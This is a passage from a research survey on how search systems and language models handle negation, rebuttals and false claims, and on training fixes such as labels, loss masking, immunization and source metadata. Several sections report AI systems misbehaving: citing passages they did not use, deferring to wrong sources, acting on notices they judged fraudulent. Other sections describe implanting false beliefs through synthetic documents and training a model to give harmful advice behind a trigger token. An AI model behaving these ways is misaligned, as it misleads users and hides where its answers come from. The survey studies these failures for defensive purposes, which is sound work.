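The first step shows that one vector can express exclusion, since a negative β_dog would be enough. The argument then depends on whether training will produce that weight, and the proof considers only matching pairs. Contrastive training also lowers the similarity of mismatched pairs, and if these include images of a cat with a dog, it could push β_dog below zero. Kim and colleagues reply that "without" appears in every such query but "dog" in only a few, so the encoder learns a general response to "without" rather than a rejection of dogs in particular.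 That reply treats the encoder as adding up separate contributions from each word, much like the toy encoder above.

The proof also assumes that the two images' vectors differ only in the dog component. This conflicts with its description of the encoders, which scale every vector to length 1, because adding a dog component lengthens the vector and scaling it back shrinks the cat component. If the cat and dog components are equal, a query for "cat" alone would score 1 for the cat-only image and 0.71 for the image with both. A search that ignored the dog would therefore already rank the correct, cat-only image higher, although the other image might still outrank images in which the cat is less prominent.

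The experiments support a weaker version of the argument, that ordinary encoders handle exclusion badly and that a separate check for the unwanted object helps. Vexler, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *NSFL*, give an example in which an image scored 0.27 for "dog and giraffe" and 0.26 for "dog but not giraffe". Kim and colleagues built a test in which every set of images includes some with the unwanted object. On the simpler version of this test, CLIP scored 63 out of 100. Removing the unwanted concept from the query vector raised the score to 73, and a separate penalty for images containing the object raised it to 83.

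But the encoders do keep some of the information needed to handle negation, even though a single cosine similarity doesn't capture it well. *Similarity Is Not Logic* found that adding "not" shifted the embeddings in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. When images were scored by that shift alone, an image without the concept ranked above one with it 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Vexler and colleagues raised an encoder's NevIR score from 26% to 51% without retraining it, by combining its similarity scores for different parts of the query.

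*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of dimensions in a vector limits which combinations of documents a search can return as its top results. This limit applies to every kind of query, and the proof does not show that vectors are specifically unable to represent negation.

The argument about images is weakest when the denial is in a document. It relies on the idea that an image can show a dog or lack one, but can't show "not a dog" as a separate feature. Text can state a denial explicitly, as in "Cakes are not baked at 450°F", so an encoder could learn to give that sentence a usefully different vector from the claim's. GritLM's 39% on NevIR is evidence that one vector per text can capture part of that difference.

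## What a model does with a retrieved rebuttal

Even if a search for "cakes baked 450°F" ranks the debunking article first, the article can still mislead the user, because the system splits, condenses and cites it before the user reads anything. The table shows what happens to the article when every step in this pipeline goes wrong.

| Stage | Text at that stage | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Article on the web | A tip on baking forums holds that cakes are normally baked at 450°F. (Several paragraphs follow.) Verdict: false. The usual setting is 350°F. | Nothing |
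| Chunk in the prompt | A tip on baking forums holds that cakes are normally baked at 450°F. Its supporters promise a dark crust. | The verdict |
| Model's answer | Cakes are normally baked at 450°F, which gives them a dark crust. | The verdict and the attribution |
| Citation | A link to the whole article | Nothing, but the article contradicts the answer |

Chunking removes the verdict before the text reaches the model, so even a perfect model could not use it. The attribution ("A tip on baking forums holds that") does reach the model, but the model drops it. Better chunks would preserve the verdict but would not stop the model from dropping the attribution.

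### Verdicts that never reach the model

The simplest systems start a new chunk after a fixed number of tokens. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) points out that this can split a sentence. If "Cakes are not normally baked at 450°F" is split after "not", the next chunk begins "normally baked at 450°F".

Many systems let neighbouring chunks overlap, so that the end of one also appears at the start of the next. This repairs a sentence split between chunks, but an overlap of 20 tokens can't connect a claim to a verdict several hundred tokens away.

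Other methods split the text where the meaning shifts. That keeps sentences whole, but in a debunking article the biggest shift comes where the author stops describing the rumour and starts refuting it, so the method may separate the two. A finer method stores each factual statement separately. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) criticises it for losing the context between statements. With this method, "The usual setting is 350°F" would be one entry and the forum tip another, with nothing to show that one corrects the other.

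*A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) compared several ways of splitting text into chunks, using Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. Overlapping the chunks brought no measurable benefit. Chunks made of whole sentences worked about as well as chunks based on meaning, at lower cost, until the prompt held about 5,000 tokens of retrieved text. Answers got worse beyond about 2,500 tokens, enough for roughly three complete 600-word articles.

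These results don't show how often chunking separates a claim from its verdict. A typical question in that set can be answered from one sentence, so a chunk containing that sentence is enough. A test for lost verdicts would need documents that state a claim in one place and reject it in another. *Breaking It Down* (2025) calls the effect of chunking on answers underexplored even for ordinary questions.

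Some systems attach a short description of the whole document to each chunk, as *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes. This would help here only if the description included the verdict on the claim. A description such as "This section discusses baking temperatures" would not be enough.

### Attributions that the model drops

The best collection of examples is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to news questions by the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Of all the answers, 14% lacked context that a reader needed, and 6% failed to separate opinion from fact.

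Copilot told Radio-Canada that the new US tariffs matched those of America's trading partners. This was the White House's explanation, which several economists had disputed, but Copilot presented it as fact. In another answer, it repeated a Czech politician's praise of NATO from an interview without attributing it. It also used an article about a radio debate but reported only one side. If one side of a debate is refuting the other, an answer like that can leave out the refutation.

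Auditors of a commercial product usually can't see which text reached the model, so they can't tell whether a chunk was lost or the model summarised it wrongly. In one case, a summarising error seems much more likely. ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the cited source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to study only 29, and climate change had intensified "25 of those 29". The error lowers the share from 86% to 11%. A chunk boundary is unlikely to have separated the 25 from the 29, because the source gives both in the same sentence.

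Satire causes a different problem, because the text may never say that its claims are false. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a comic segment from Radio France as evidence and gave its title, "Charline Explodes the Facts". Perplexity based part of an answer about Tesla on a satirical column. In May 2024, Google's newly launched AI Overviews recommended eating one small rock a day, repeating a joke from the satirical site The Onion. Keeping the whole article together doesn't help if the reader has to know the programme or publication to recognise the satire.

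The assistants had improved since the BBC's first round of tests in December 2024. In the BBC's data, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share that confused fact with opinion fell from 12% to 3%. The comparison is rough because the rounds used different versions of the products and only 362 and 237 answers. The EBU's journalists were also judging how the assistants treated their own employers' work. Their prompts asked the assistants to use that work where possible, which may have encouraged some false attributions.

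### Answers about claims that fact-checkers have rejected

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six chatbots with web access about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, 2026). They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?"

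The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. To count as debunking a story, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, assess the story or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. Compared with the first page of ordinary search results, chatbots left a story completely unchallenged less often, and the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's failed to debunk most of them. These comparisons are rough because they cover only 15 stories. Google also objected that such queries are rare.

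One Meta AI answer included a partial correction. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published the story, which came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. A person who stops reading early sees only the claim, as with a debunking article that puts its verdict at the end.

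According to research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, also reported by NPR, AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, and fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. The benefit in training is consistent with the difference noted earlier between a real fact-check and a false document with a notice above it.

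Web search did not make chatbots more reliable at first. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading tools repeated false news claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The tools declined to answer 31% of the time in 2024 and never in 2025. Among the prompts they answered, the rate of false claims rose from about 26% to 35%. If all the other answers were debunks, debunks also rose, from 51% to 65% of all responses. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate of false claims at about 28% by January 2026, though the set of tools had changed.

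### Citations to pages that disagree

AI search summaries sometimes cite pages that contradict them. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. They split the summaries into 98,020 claims and used an automated check to compare each claim with the pages cited for it. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%.

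About 4,000 claims cited pages that contradicted them. Debunking articles may account for few of these, since the count also includes plain errors such as wrong dates, and Google showed fewer summaries for politically sensitive searches. The credibility of the cited site made little difference to whether it supported the claim, so citing more fact-checkers would not be enough to stop models from misreporting their sources.

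An analysis by the AI company Oumi gives much higher figures, but it counted whole answers, each of which contains many claims. According to *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* (The Decoder), the linked pages did not fully support 37% of correct answers under Gemini 2 and 56% under Gemini 3. If each answer makes seven claims, and each claim has an independent 11% chance of lacking support, 56% of answers will contain at least one unsupported claim. The two studies may therefore have found about the same level of error.

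A citation can also mislead readers about where an answer came from, because the model may have taken the answer from its weights and then attached a retrieved page to it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured this in *Cited but Unused*. They looked for answers containing a number, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They then replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. If they change 1990 to 2015 in every passage and the model still answers 1990, the answer came from its weights.

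Six open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered from memory rather than from the passage in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that the researchers could classify. Qwen2.5-7B relied on memory more when the passage looked absurd. Its rate was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off.

With the standard change of 18 to 40 years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 35 times and attached a citation every time. None of the 35 cited passages contained the number it gave, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage. More surprisingly, an automated check barely separated these answers from the rest. The check used a natural language inference model, like the one in the medical search system, to compare each answer with its cited passage. Its AUC was 0.532, where 0.5 is chance, and on average it rated the memory-based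 answers as better supported than the others, at 0.329 against 0.214.

Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That may be true in ordinary use, but no passage in this test agreed on the disputed number. More likely, the rest of the cited passage matched the answer, and the checker gave too little weight to the one detail that didn't. A check of the cake answer could fail even more easily if it covered only the opening chunk of the debunking article, which contains the claim almost word for word.

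In these tests the model's memory was usually right and the edited passage wrong, but with a rumour it can be the other way round. A model that learned 450°F in training could retrieve the rebuttal, answer 450°F anyway and cite the rebuttal. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave the number in the passage and the number from memory, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. The other five models did this six times between them. This kind of answer is more useful because it would at least show the user both temperatures.

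### How much weight a source gets

Even when a rebuttal reaches the prompt intact, the model might not rely on it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested how a source's stated credibility affects four frontier models, two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude 5 models. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. The sentence attributed the endorsement to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or another source.

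Every source changed some of the models' answers, and sources presented as authoritative changed far more than the user's own opinion did. Answers from a lookup tool were particularly persuasive. In a separate test, the models were told that the source was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and they adopted its wrong answer more often as the figure rose.

Some of this is reasonable. Suppose a question has *n* options and a source with accuracy *a* spreads its mistakes evenly among the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, its endorsement multiplies the odds of the endorsed option against the model's own answer by

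a(n − 1) / (1 − a)

With ten options, and a source whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, an endorsement multiplies the odds of the endorsed answer against the model's own by 2.25 if the source is right 20% of the time, by 9 at 50% and by 81 at 90%. If the model gave its own answer a probability of 80% and the endorsed one 5%, the odds started at 1 to 16. The 50% source raises them to 9 to 16, so the model's answer is still more likely, while the 90% source raises them to 81 to 16. Switching for the 90% source would be sensible even though the endorsed answer happens to be wrong, but switching for the 20% source would not.

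This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a source's reliability barely affected how much models changed their answers. The results probably differ because Shapira and colleagues described how reliable the source was, while the earlier study left models to judge that themselves. Models also have to judge reliability themselves when retrieved pages disagree. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that retrieval systems often rely too heavily on the less credible source, and it tests adding background on each outlet to the prompt.

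If a search tool returns the opening chunk of a debunking article without the verdict, a respected fact-checker's name on it may make the model more likely to believe the rumour. The experiment did not test this, but its results on tools and authoritative references suggest it.

Making a model less likely to change its answers is a poor solution. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Prompts telling a model not to give in to the user also made it less responsive to good sources. When Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 weights that supported deference to users in two small open models, the models also accepted fewer correct answers from experts and textbooks. A system made less likely to accept a user's false claim may therefore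 also be less likely to accept a fact-check it retrieves.

### Acting on a claim the model distrusts

A model can also correctly identify a claim as false and still act as if it were true. An assistant might read the whole debunking article, agree that 450°F is wrong and still set the oven to 450°F because the user asked it to.

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this gap with 196 false notices, each paired with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. Some asked for passwords or payments, and others announced changes to schedules, places or procedures. Each model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. It then received a user's request to act on the notice, along with simulated tools for tasks such as making payments and updating a calendar. The table gives the share of notices that each model acted on.

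| Model | False notices, no rating | False notices, rating first | False notices it had rated 1 to 3 | False notices, rating and warning | Genuine notices, rating first | Genuine notices, rating and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
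| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

Every model acted on many notices that it had rated untrustworthy. Asking models to rate the notices reduced harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average, so a test that always asks for ratings makes models look safer than they would be in normal use.

The user's request affected whether the model acted on a notice more than the model's credibility rating did. When users just forwarded a notice and asked the assistant to handle it appropriately, the rate of action on notices rated low in credibility fell from 67% to 27%. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the ratings by about one point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

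The figures make some of these actions look harder to defend than they are. An assistant can't check whether a meeting has really moved, and following a direct instruction to update the calendar is not clearly a mistake. Gemini refused every request for passwords or payments and acted only on notices about logistics. The scoring also ignored whether a model warned the user while carrying out the task.

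Kanaan and colleagues also tried "prebunking", which gives the model examples of misleading messages together with refutations. It never did better than a plain warning. But the plain warning also almost halved the share of genuine notices that Gemini acted on.

Training worked better than prompting. The researchers finetuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the correct action. They trained control models only on genuine notices, then tested all the models on 204 real attacks taken from fact-checking archives and scam text messages.

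| Model and test | Real attacks acted on, untrained | Real attacks acted on, control training | Real attacks acted on, full training | Genuine requests completed, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 78% | 97% | 27% | 97% |
| Llama, no rating | 92% | 98% | 71% | 99% |
| Gemma, rating first | 87% | 99% | 16% | 84% |
| Gemma, no rating | 94% | 99% | 44% | 99% |

The control training made both models more willing to act on attacks, presumably because every example rewarded following the notice's instructions. The refusals reversed this, but much of the protection depended on asking for a rating first. Without that step, Llama's results varied so much across three training runs that the improvement over the control models could be due to chance. The tests used the same tools as the training, so it is unclear whether the caution would carry over to an assistant with different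 tools.

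## Fixes in training data and training method

To stop a model from learning a rejected claim, developers can change the documents that repeat it or change how the model trains on them. Much of the evidence comes from related problems, such as toxic text or invented facts, so it applies only indirectly to refutations.

### What to do with a refutation

Suppose the only training data about an obscure rumour is ten forum posts that assert it and thirty fact-checks that reject it. Each post gives the rumour's false figure once, and each fact-check gives both the false figure and the correct one once. A model that ignored labels and reproduced each figure in proportion to how often it appears would give the false answer in 40 cases out of 70.

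| What the developer does with the thirty fact-checks | False figure appears | Correct figure appears | Chance of the false answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them, with their labels | 40 times | 30 times | 57% | The result depends on how well the model uses labels |
| Removes them | 10 times | Never | 100% | The corrections disappear too |
| Keeps them and adds thirty documents with the correct figure | 40 times | 60 times | 40% | Someone has to write and check the new documents |
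| Rewrites them to give only the correct figure | 10 times | 30 times | 25% | The model learns less about the rumour |

The 57% is a worst case. If the model fully used the labels, it would learn only the correct figure from the fact-checks, and the rate would drop to 25%.

Removal works worst here because it leaves the posts in the training data. A developer could filter out every document that mentions the rumour, including the posts, but then the model would have no information about it when a user brought it up. A model trained this way couldn't list common student mistakes for a teacher or explain to a worried parent where a vaccine story came from.

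Experiments on toxic text suggest that this loss is real. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) continued training OLMo 1B, a small open model whose developers had filtered toxic text out of its data. They trained some versions on Reddit discussions that the original filter had rejected. The version trained without this text was the worst at recognising toxic comments, and training on only the harmless sentences from Reddit didn't help. Rumours may be easier to recognise than abuse, since a model can compare a rumour with facts it has learned, but it may have learned none about an obscure subject.

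A filter can also remove only part of a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens suppressed an unwanted area of knowledge with less damage to everything else than removing whole documents. The only side effect was a slight loss in biology, a neighbouring subject. The same method could cut the sentence that repeats the claim from a fact-check. This would keep the correct figure but leave the verdict of "false" with nothing to refer to.

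If the developer adds the correct fact, where it appears probably matters. A correction at the end of a debunking article trains the model to write 350 after several paragraphs about the 450°F tip, but a user who asks for an oven temperature doesn't include those paragraphs in the prompt. In the toy model from the section on refutations, the false answer became less likely when the correct figure appeared in separate documents, without the label. A short recipe that gives 350°F may therefore help more than another sentence at the end of the fact-check.

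Rewriting is cheap by the standards of model training. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate 20 million tokens of synthetic documents with a small Claude model. At that rate, rewriting a million fact-checks of 500 tokens each would cost about $2,000. Accuracy is a harder problem, because a rewriting model that got the verdict wrong would turn a correction into an assertion of the false claim. Rewriting is also a poor fit for historical documents, since rewritten propaganda is no longer a record of what the propagandists wrote.

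A careful rewrite can keep some knowledge of the rumour without repeating the number 450: "The usual setting is 350°F. A popular tip recommends a much hotter oven, which burns the outside before the middle is done." The stories of well-behaved AI systems that Tice and colleagues added to pretraining similarly showed the rejected option together with a better one. But a model trained only on this version might not recognise the tip when a user quotes the figure.

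### Model immunization

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and proposes finetuning models on false claims that carry an explicit label and a correction. The title refers to the idea in psychology that people resist a misleading argument better after meeting a weakened form of it. The paper recommends that the false claims make up 5 to 10% of the finetuning tokens, with true material making up the rest.

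Raza and colleagues collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers and paired each with a correction. They mixed these with 30,609 true question-and-answer pairs and finetuned four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The false claims are exactly 5% of the examples, so they seem to have measured the dose in the main experiment as a share of examples rather than tokens.

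On average, the models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40% to 53%. They rejected 76% of 200 new false claims, up from 46%. The next table shows how different doses affected Mistral 7B. MMLU is a general test of academic knowledge.

| Dose | TruthfulQA | New false claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
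| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

The baseline is the original chat model, which had none of this finetuning, so some of the gain could come from the 30,609 true pairs or from practice at short factual answers. The steady rise between 2% and 10% is better evidence that the corrections themselves contributed.

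The effect of the training is less clear, because the rejection test contained only false claims. A model that called every statement false would have scored 100%. MMLU would not reveal this habit, since its questions are multiple choice and don't require the model to accept or reject a claim. The test of whether the training transfers to other topics has the same weakness. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84% of false health claims, 69% of false science claims and 62% of false political claims. It may have learned something general about how misinformation sounds, as Raza and colleagues hope, or it may have become more likely to reject any claim. They list excessive refusal among the risks.

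Raza and colleagues' immunization proposal relies on labels to keep the model from absorbing the falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues' warnings did not prevent this for plausible claims, even though the model could read the warnings. Two differences help reconcile these results. In immunization, the text after the false claim corrects it, while Slocum and colleagues' documents went on arguing for it for several hundred words. Slocum and colleagues also usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents about one claim to implant it, even without a warning. Raza and colleagues spread their training over 1,611 claims with one correction each, which might have been too little to implant the claims under any label.

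A test that asks the model to reject a false claim stated in the question mostly measures in-context reading, so it doesn't show what the model answers when the question leaves the claim out. TruthfulQA comes closer to testing that, but its questions don't specifically target the 1,611 training claims. Asking the finetuned models plain questions about those claims would show whether finetuning had led them to repeat any of the claims as true.

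### Masking the label and masking the claim

Loss masking lets a model see some tokens in training without learning to produce them. The loss becomes

L = −Σ aᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where aᵢ is 1 for an ordinary token and 0 for a masked one. A masked token adds nothing to the loss itself, but it remains part of the text that the model uses to predict later tokens. The effect depends on which tokens the developer masks. Here is the toy model again, with a notice above the cake claim.

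| Masked text | What the model learns to write | Probability of 450 without the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The notice and the claim | 29% |
| The notice | The claim | 29% |
| The claim | The notice and whatever follows the claim | 2% |

Masking the notice leaves the claim's part of the loss unchanged. This suited Slocum and colleagues, who masked their prefix but still wanted the model to believe the claim. When they also trained on the prefix, belief fell somewhat, most clearly on Context Comparison and on questions about the claim's consequences. A developer who masks a falsity label could therefore, if anything, strengthen the model's belief in the claim.

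Masking the claim means the model is no longer directly trained to write 450. It still reads the claim and learns to predict "Verdict: false" after it, which is close to what a developer would want from a fact-check. Wang and colleagues built their method on this idea. When they masked the toxic sentences in the Reddit discussions, the model recognised toxicity better than a model trained on every sentence, and its own writing was much less toxic.

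Their second experiment shows how much a model can learn despite masking. They finetuned OLMo 1B on short texts about fictional authors and masked only the authors' names.

| Training | Answers that contain an author's name | Fully correct answers about the authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% |

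The untrained model often copied the name from the question. The masked model almost stopped writing the names, yet it still learned most of what ordinary training taught about the people. That was the aim here, but it would be a problem for a developer trying to keep a model from learning a rumour. If the developer masks only "450°F" in "Cakes are normally baked at 450°F, which gives them a dark crust and a rapid rise", the model still trains on the words about the crust and the rise. It might avoid the number and recommend a very hot oven anyway, much as Tian and Rizoiu's model kept the story about arson arrests without the inflated figure. The developer has to mask the whole claim and the reasons given for it.

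The last row of the table shows a stronger method, which lowers the probability of the marked tokens instead of ignoring them. It suppressed the names best, but on toxic text it also made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts. If applied to a rumour, it could keep the model from stating the false figure even when a user asks what the rumour is.

Either method needs software that can find the right words. Wang and colleagues used a simple classifier that scores each sentence for toxicity. For a refutation, the software would have to separate the sentences that repeat the claim from those that answer it. Models still make mistakes with this use–mention distinction. Masking the correction by accident would remove the most useful sentence in the article.

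Chat data gives developers a simpler option because the false claim and its correction can go in separate messages. Developers usually mask the user's messages and train only on the assistant's replies. In Slocum and colleagues' synthetic chats, this reduced belief in the false claims compared with training on both sides, even though the replies asserted them. Masking should reduce belief further if the false claim appears only in the user's message and the reply contains only the correction. Immunization may benefit from this, but Raza and colleagues don't describe which tokens they trained on.

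### Teaching a model to learn less from unreliable text

Masking requires a decision about every passage, so it would be more convenient if the model itself learned less from text marked as unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that ordinary training can produce this behaviour, which they call implicit meta-learning. The model learns how much to learn from each kind of text without being explicitly trained to do so.

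The researchers used Pythia 2.8B, an open model, and a database of 4,000 famous people with six facts about each, such as occupation and nationality. They replaced each name with a random alias, so a question might read "What did xyz do?" A separate short text, the definition, linked the alias to the person. Every definition began with one of two tags, which were random six-letter strings with no meaning of their own. The experiment had two stages.

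| Stage | Tag | Example definition | Questions and answers in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | The answers about xyz are true of Cleopatra |
| 1 | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | The answers about abc are never true of Socrates |
| 2 | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

In stage 1, the model could learn that definitions under the reliable tag helped it predict the answers, while definitions under the unreliable tag did not. In stage 2, it trained only on definitions of new aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked it about these aliases and scored the answers as if both kinds of definition were correct. Any difference in scores between the two kinds had to come from what the model had learned about the tags.

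The model correctly answered more questions about the aliases under the reliable tag. The result held over 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases. The paper calls the differences "small but significant" and gives their size only in graphs. The gap was larger for direct questions about the name behind an alias.

During training, the model predicted both kinds of definition equally well. It had learned the words of "qwe is Curie" as thoroughly as those of "bgn is Darwin" but used them less when it answered questions. A developer who watched only the training loss would miss this difference.

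The tag has to be consistent. The model ignored the tags when each was right only half the time. When they were right 95% of the time, it relied on them so heavily that it used wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable tag. Notices on the web vary far more in wording and placement than a fixed tag does, which may be one reason why changing the apparent source made so little difference in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

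Even a perfectly consistent tag didn't stop the model from learning some of the false links. In stage 1, the model did slightly worse on aliases with an unreliable definition than on aliases with no definition, although the training data contained five answers about each alias that contradicted the definition.

The effect was stronger in larger models. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, and it also appeared in Llama 2 7B and larger GPT-Neo models. Size probably matters partly because the smallest models don't know enough about the famous people to benefit from a definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found a weak version in a very small model they trained from scratch on number puzzles, so the effect doesn't depend on earlier training on ordinary text.

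Larger batches weakened the effect. A batch is the set of examples the model processes before each weight update. When a single batch held nearly the whole dataset, the effect essentially disappeared. This fits one proposed explanation, that the randomness of small batches pushes the model towards weights where useful definitions and their answers produce similar updates. But accuracy fell on every kind of question as the batches grew, so the weaker effect may just reflect worse learning.

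One result remains unexplained. In stage 2, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave some definitions a tag the model had never seen. When they asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the *reliable* tag. If training had taught the model to trust the reliable tag, it should have done better on the definitions with that tag, as it did when they combined the two stages into one. Perhaps the model mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag. That would explain why it did worse with the unreliable tag than with the new one, but not why it also did worse with the reliable tag.

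The model learned less from text under the unreliable tag, which is the useful part of the result for falsity labels. But the definitions under that tag in stage 2 were as correct as the others, and the model still used them less. A label of this kind would therefore also weaken learning from any true statements under it, such as the many that a retracted paper usually contains.

### A tag that a model obeys

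Sutradhar and Roger show more directly that training can give a tag a meaning. They used the tagged documents discussed earlier to try to build a single model that would accept any fact placed in the tag. Ordinary synthetic document finetuning (SDF) needs a new training run for each false fact. Prompt-conditioned SDF covers many facts in one run, with each document following a tag that contains its own fact. The researchers then put a false fact that the model had never trained on into the tag and asked questions about it.

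Before training, Qwen3-8B acted on such facts without mentioning where they came from in 9% of its answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The number of different facts mattered more than the number of documents about each one. In a separate test with only 40 facts, going from one document per fact to 500 raised the share only from 21% to 32%.

The internal test that counts words such as "false" and "wrong" also showed the change. When a tag contained a false fact, the count at the end of the tag was 0.534 in the original model and 0.013 in the trained one, about the same as for true facts (0.010).

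The headline figures are for facts produced by the same generator as the training facts. For false claims from two public datasets, the share rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the tagged facts about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. It seems to have learned to follow the tag rather than to believe its contents.

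All this training teaches a model to accept claims. The same method could plausibly teach it to reject them, though this is an inference. Sutradhar and Roger included some true facts in their training so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood, which suggests they thought it could. Training a model to reject claims would use thousands of different claims labelled as false, each followed by text that treats the claim as false.

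Such a model would be better at *reading* labelled claims, because in these tests the fact was in the prompt when the model answered. Slocum and colleagues' warnings showed that reading the labels correctly is not enough. Laubrock's finetuning, which repaired models' judgements of negated statements, has the same limitation. A fix for training has to change what the weights retain from a labelled document when the document is no longer in the prompt.

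O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested something closer to this, for behaviour instead of facts. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model, then trained the model on about 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems may behave badly for research purposes in contexts with the token and behave normally elsewhere. They then finetuned the model on harmful financial, medical and sporting advice with the token in the system prompt, removed the token, and asked the model for advice.

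| Preparation | Harmful advice without the token | Other misbehaviour without the token |
|---|---|---|
| Same system prompt, no explanatory documents | 49% | 41% |
| Explanatory documents first | 21% | 17% |

The system prompt alone did not protect the model, so the explanation in the documents mattered. The protection was partial, and prompts that resembled the training prompts brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token. The method also did not work reliably in 30- and 550-billion-parameter models from the same family. A plain system prompt instruction describing the model as giving harmful advice worked better overall. Similarly, in Slocum and colleagues' chats, the instruction to pretend worked better than a warning.

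This suggests using many examples to teach a model what a falsity label means before training it on labelled false documents. General explanations of fake documents did not help Slocum and colleagues' model, but they described the technique and didn't define the particular label that appeared later. Training may also affect facts and advice differently. A model can withhold harmful advice outside the marked context and still be able to give it, while a false belief affects any answer that depends on it.

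### Source metadata in pretraining

Pretraining is a natural stage for adding labels, since developers usually know where a web page came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), each document begins with its web address, in a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses documents without addresses so that the model also works without them.

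Some labels help training more than others. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compares web addresses with quality scores and with labels for topic and format. A model trained with full addresses on 60 billion tokens matched the average test results of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels did not noticeably speed up training. This is a little discouraging for falsity labels, which resemble quality scores more than they resemble addresses. Perhaps the model could already judge quality and topic from the text, whereas the address added new information. A falsity label on a convincing hoax would also add new information.

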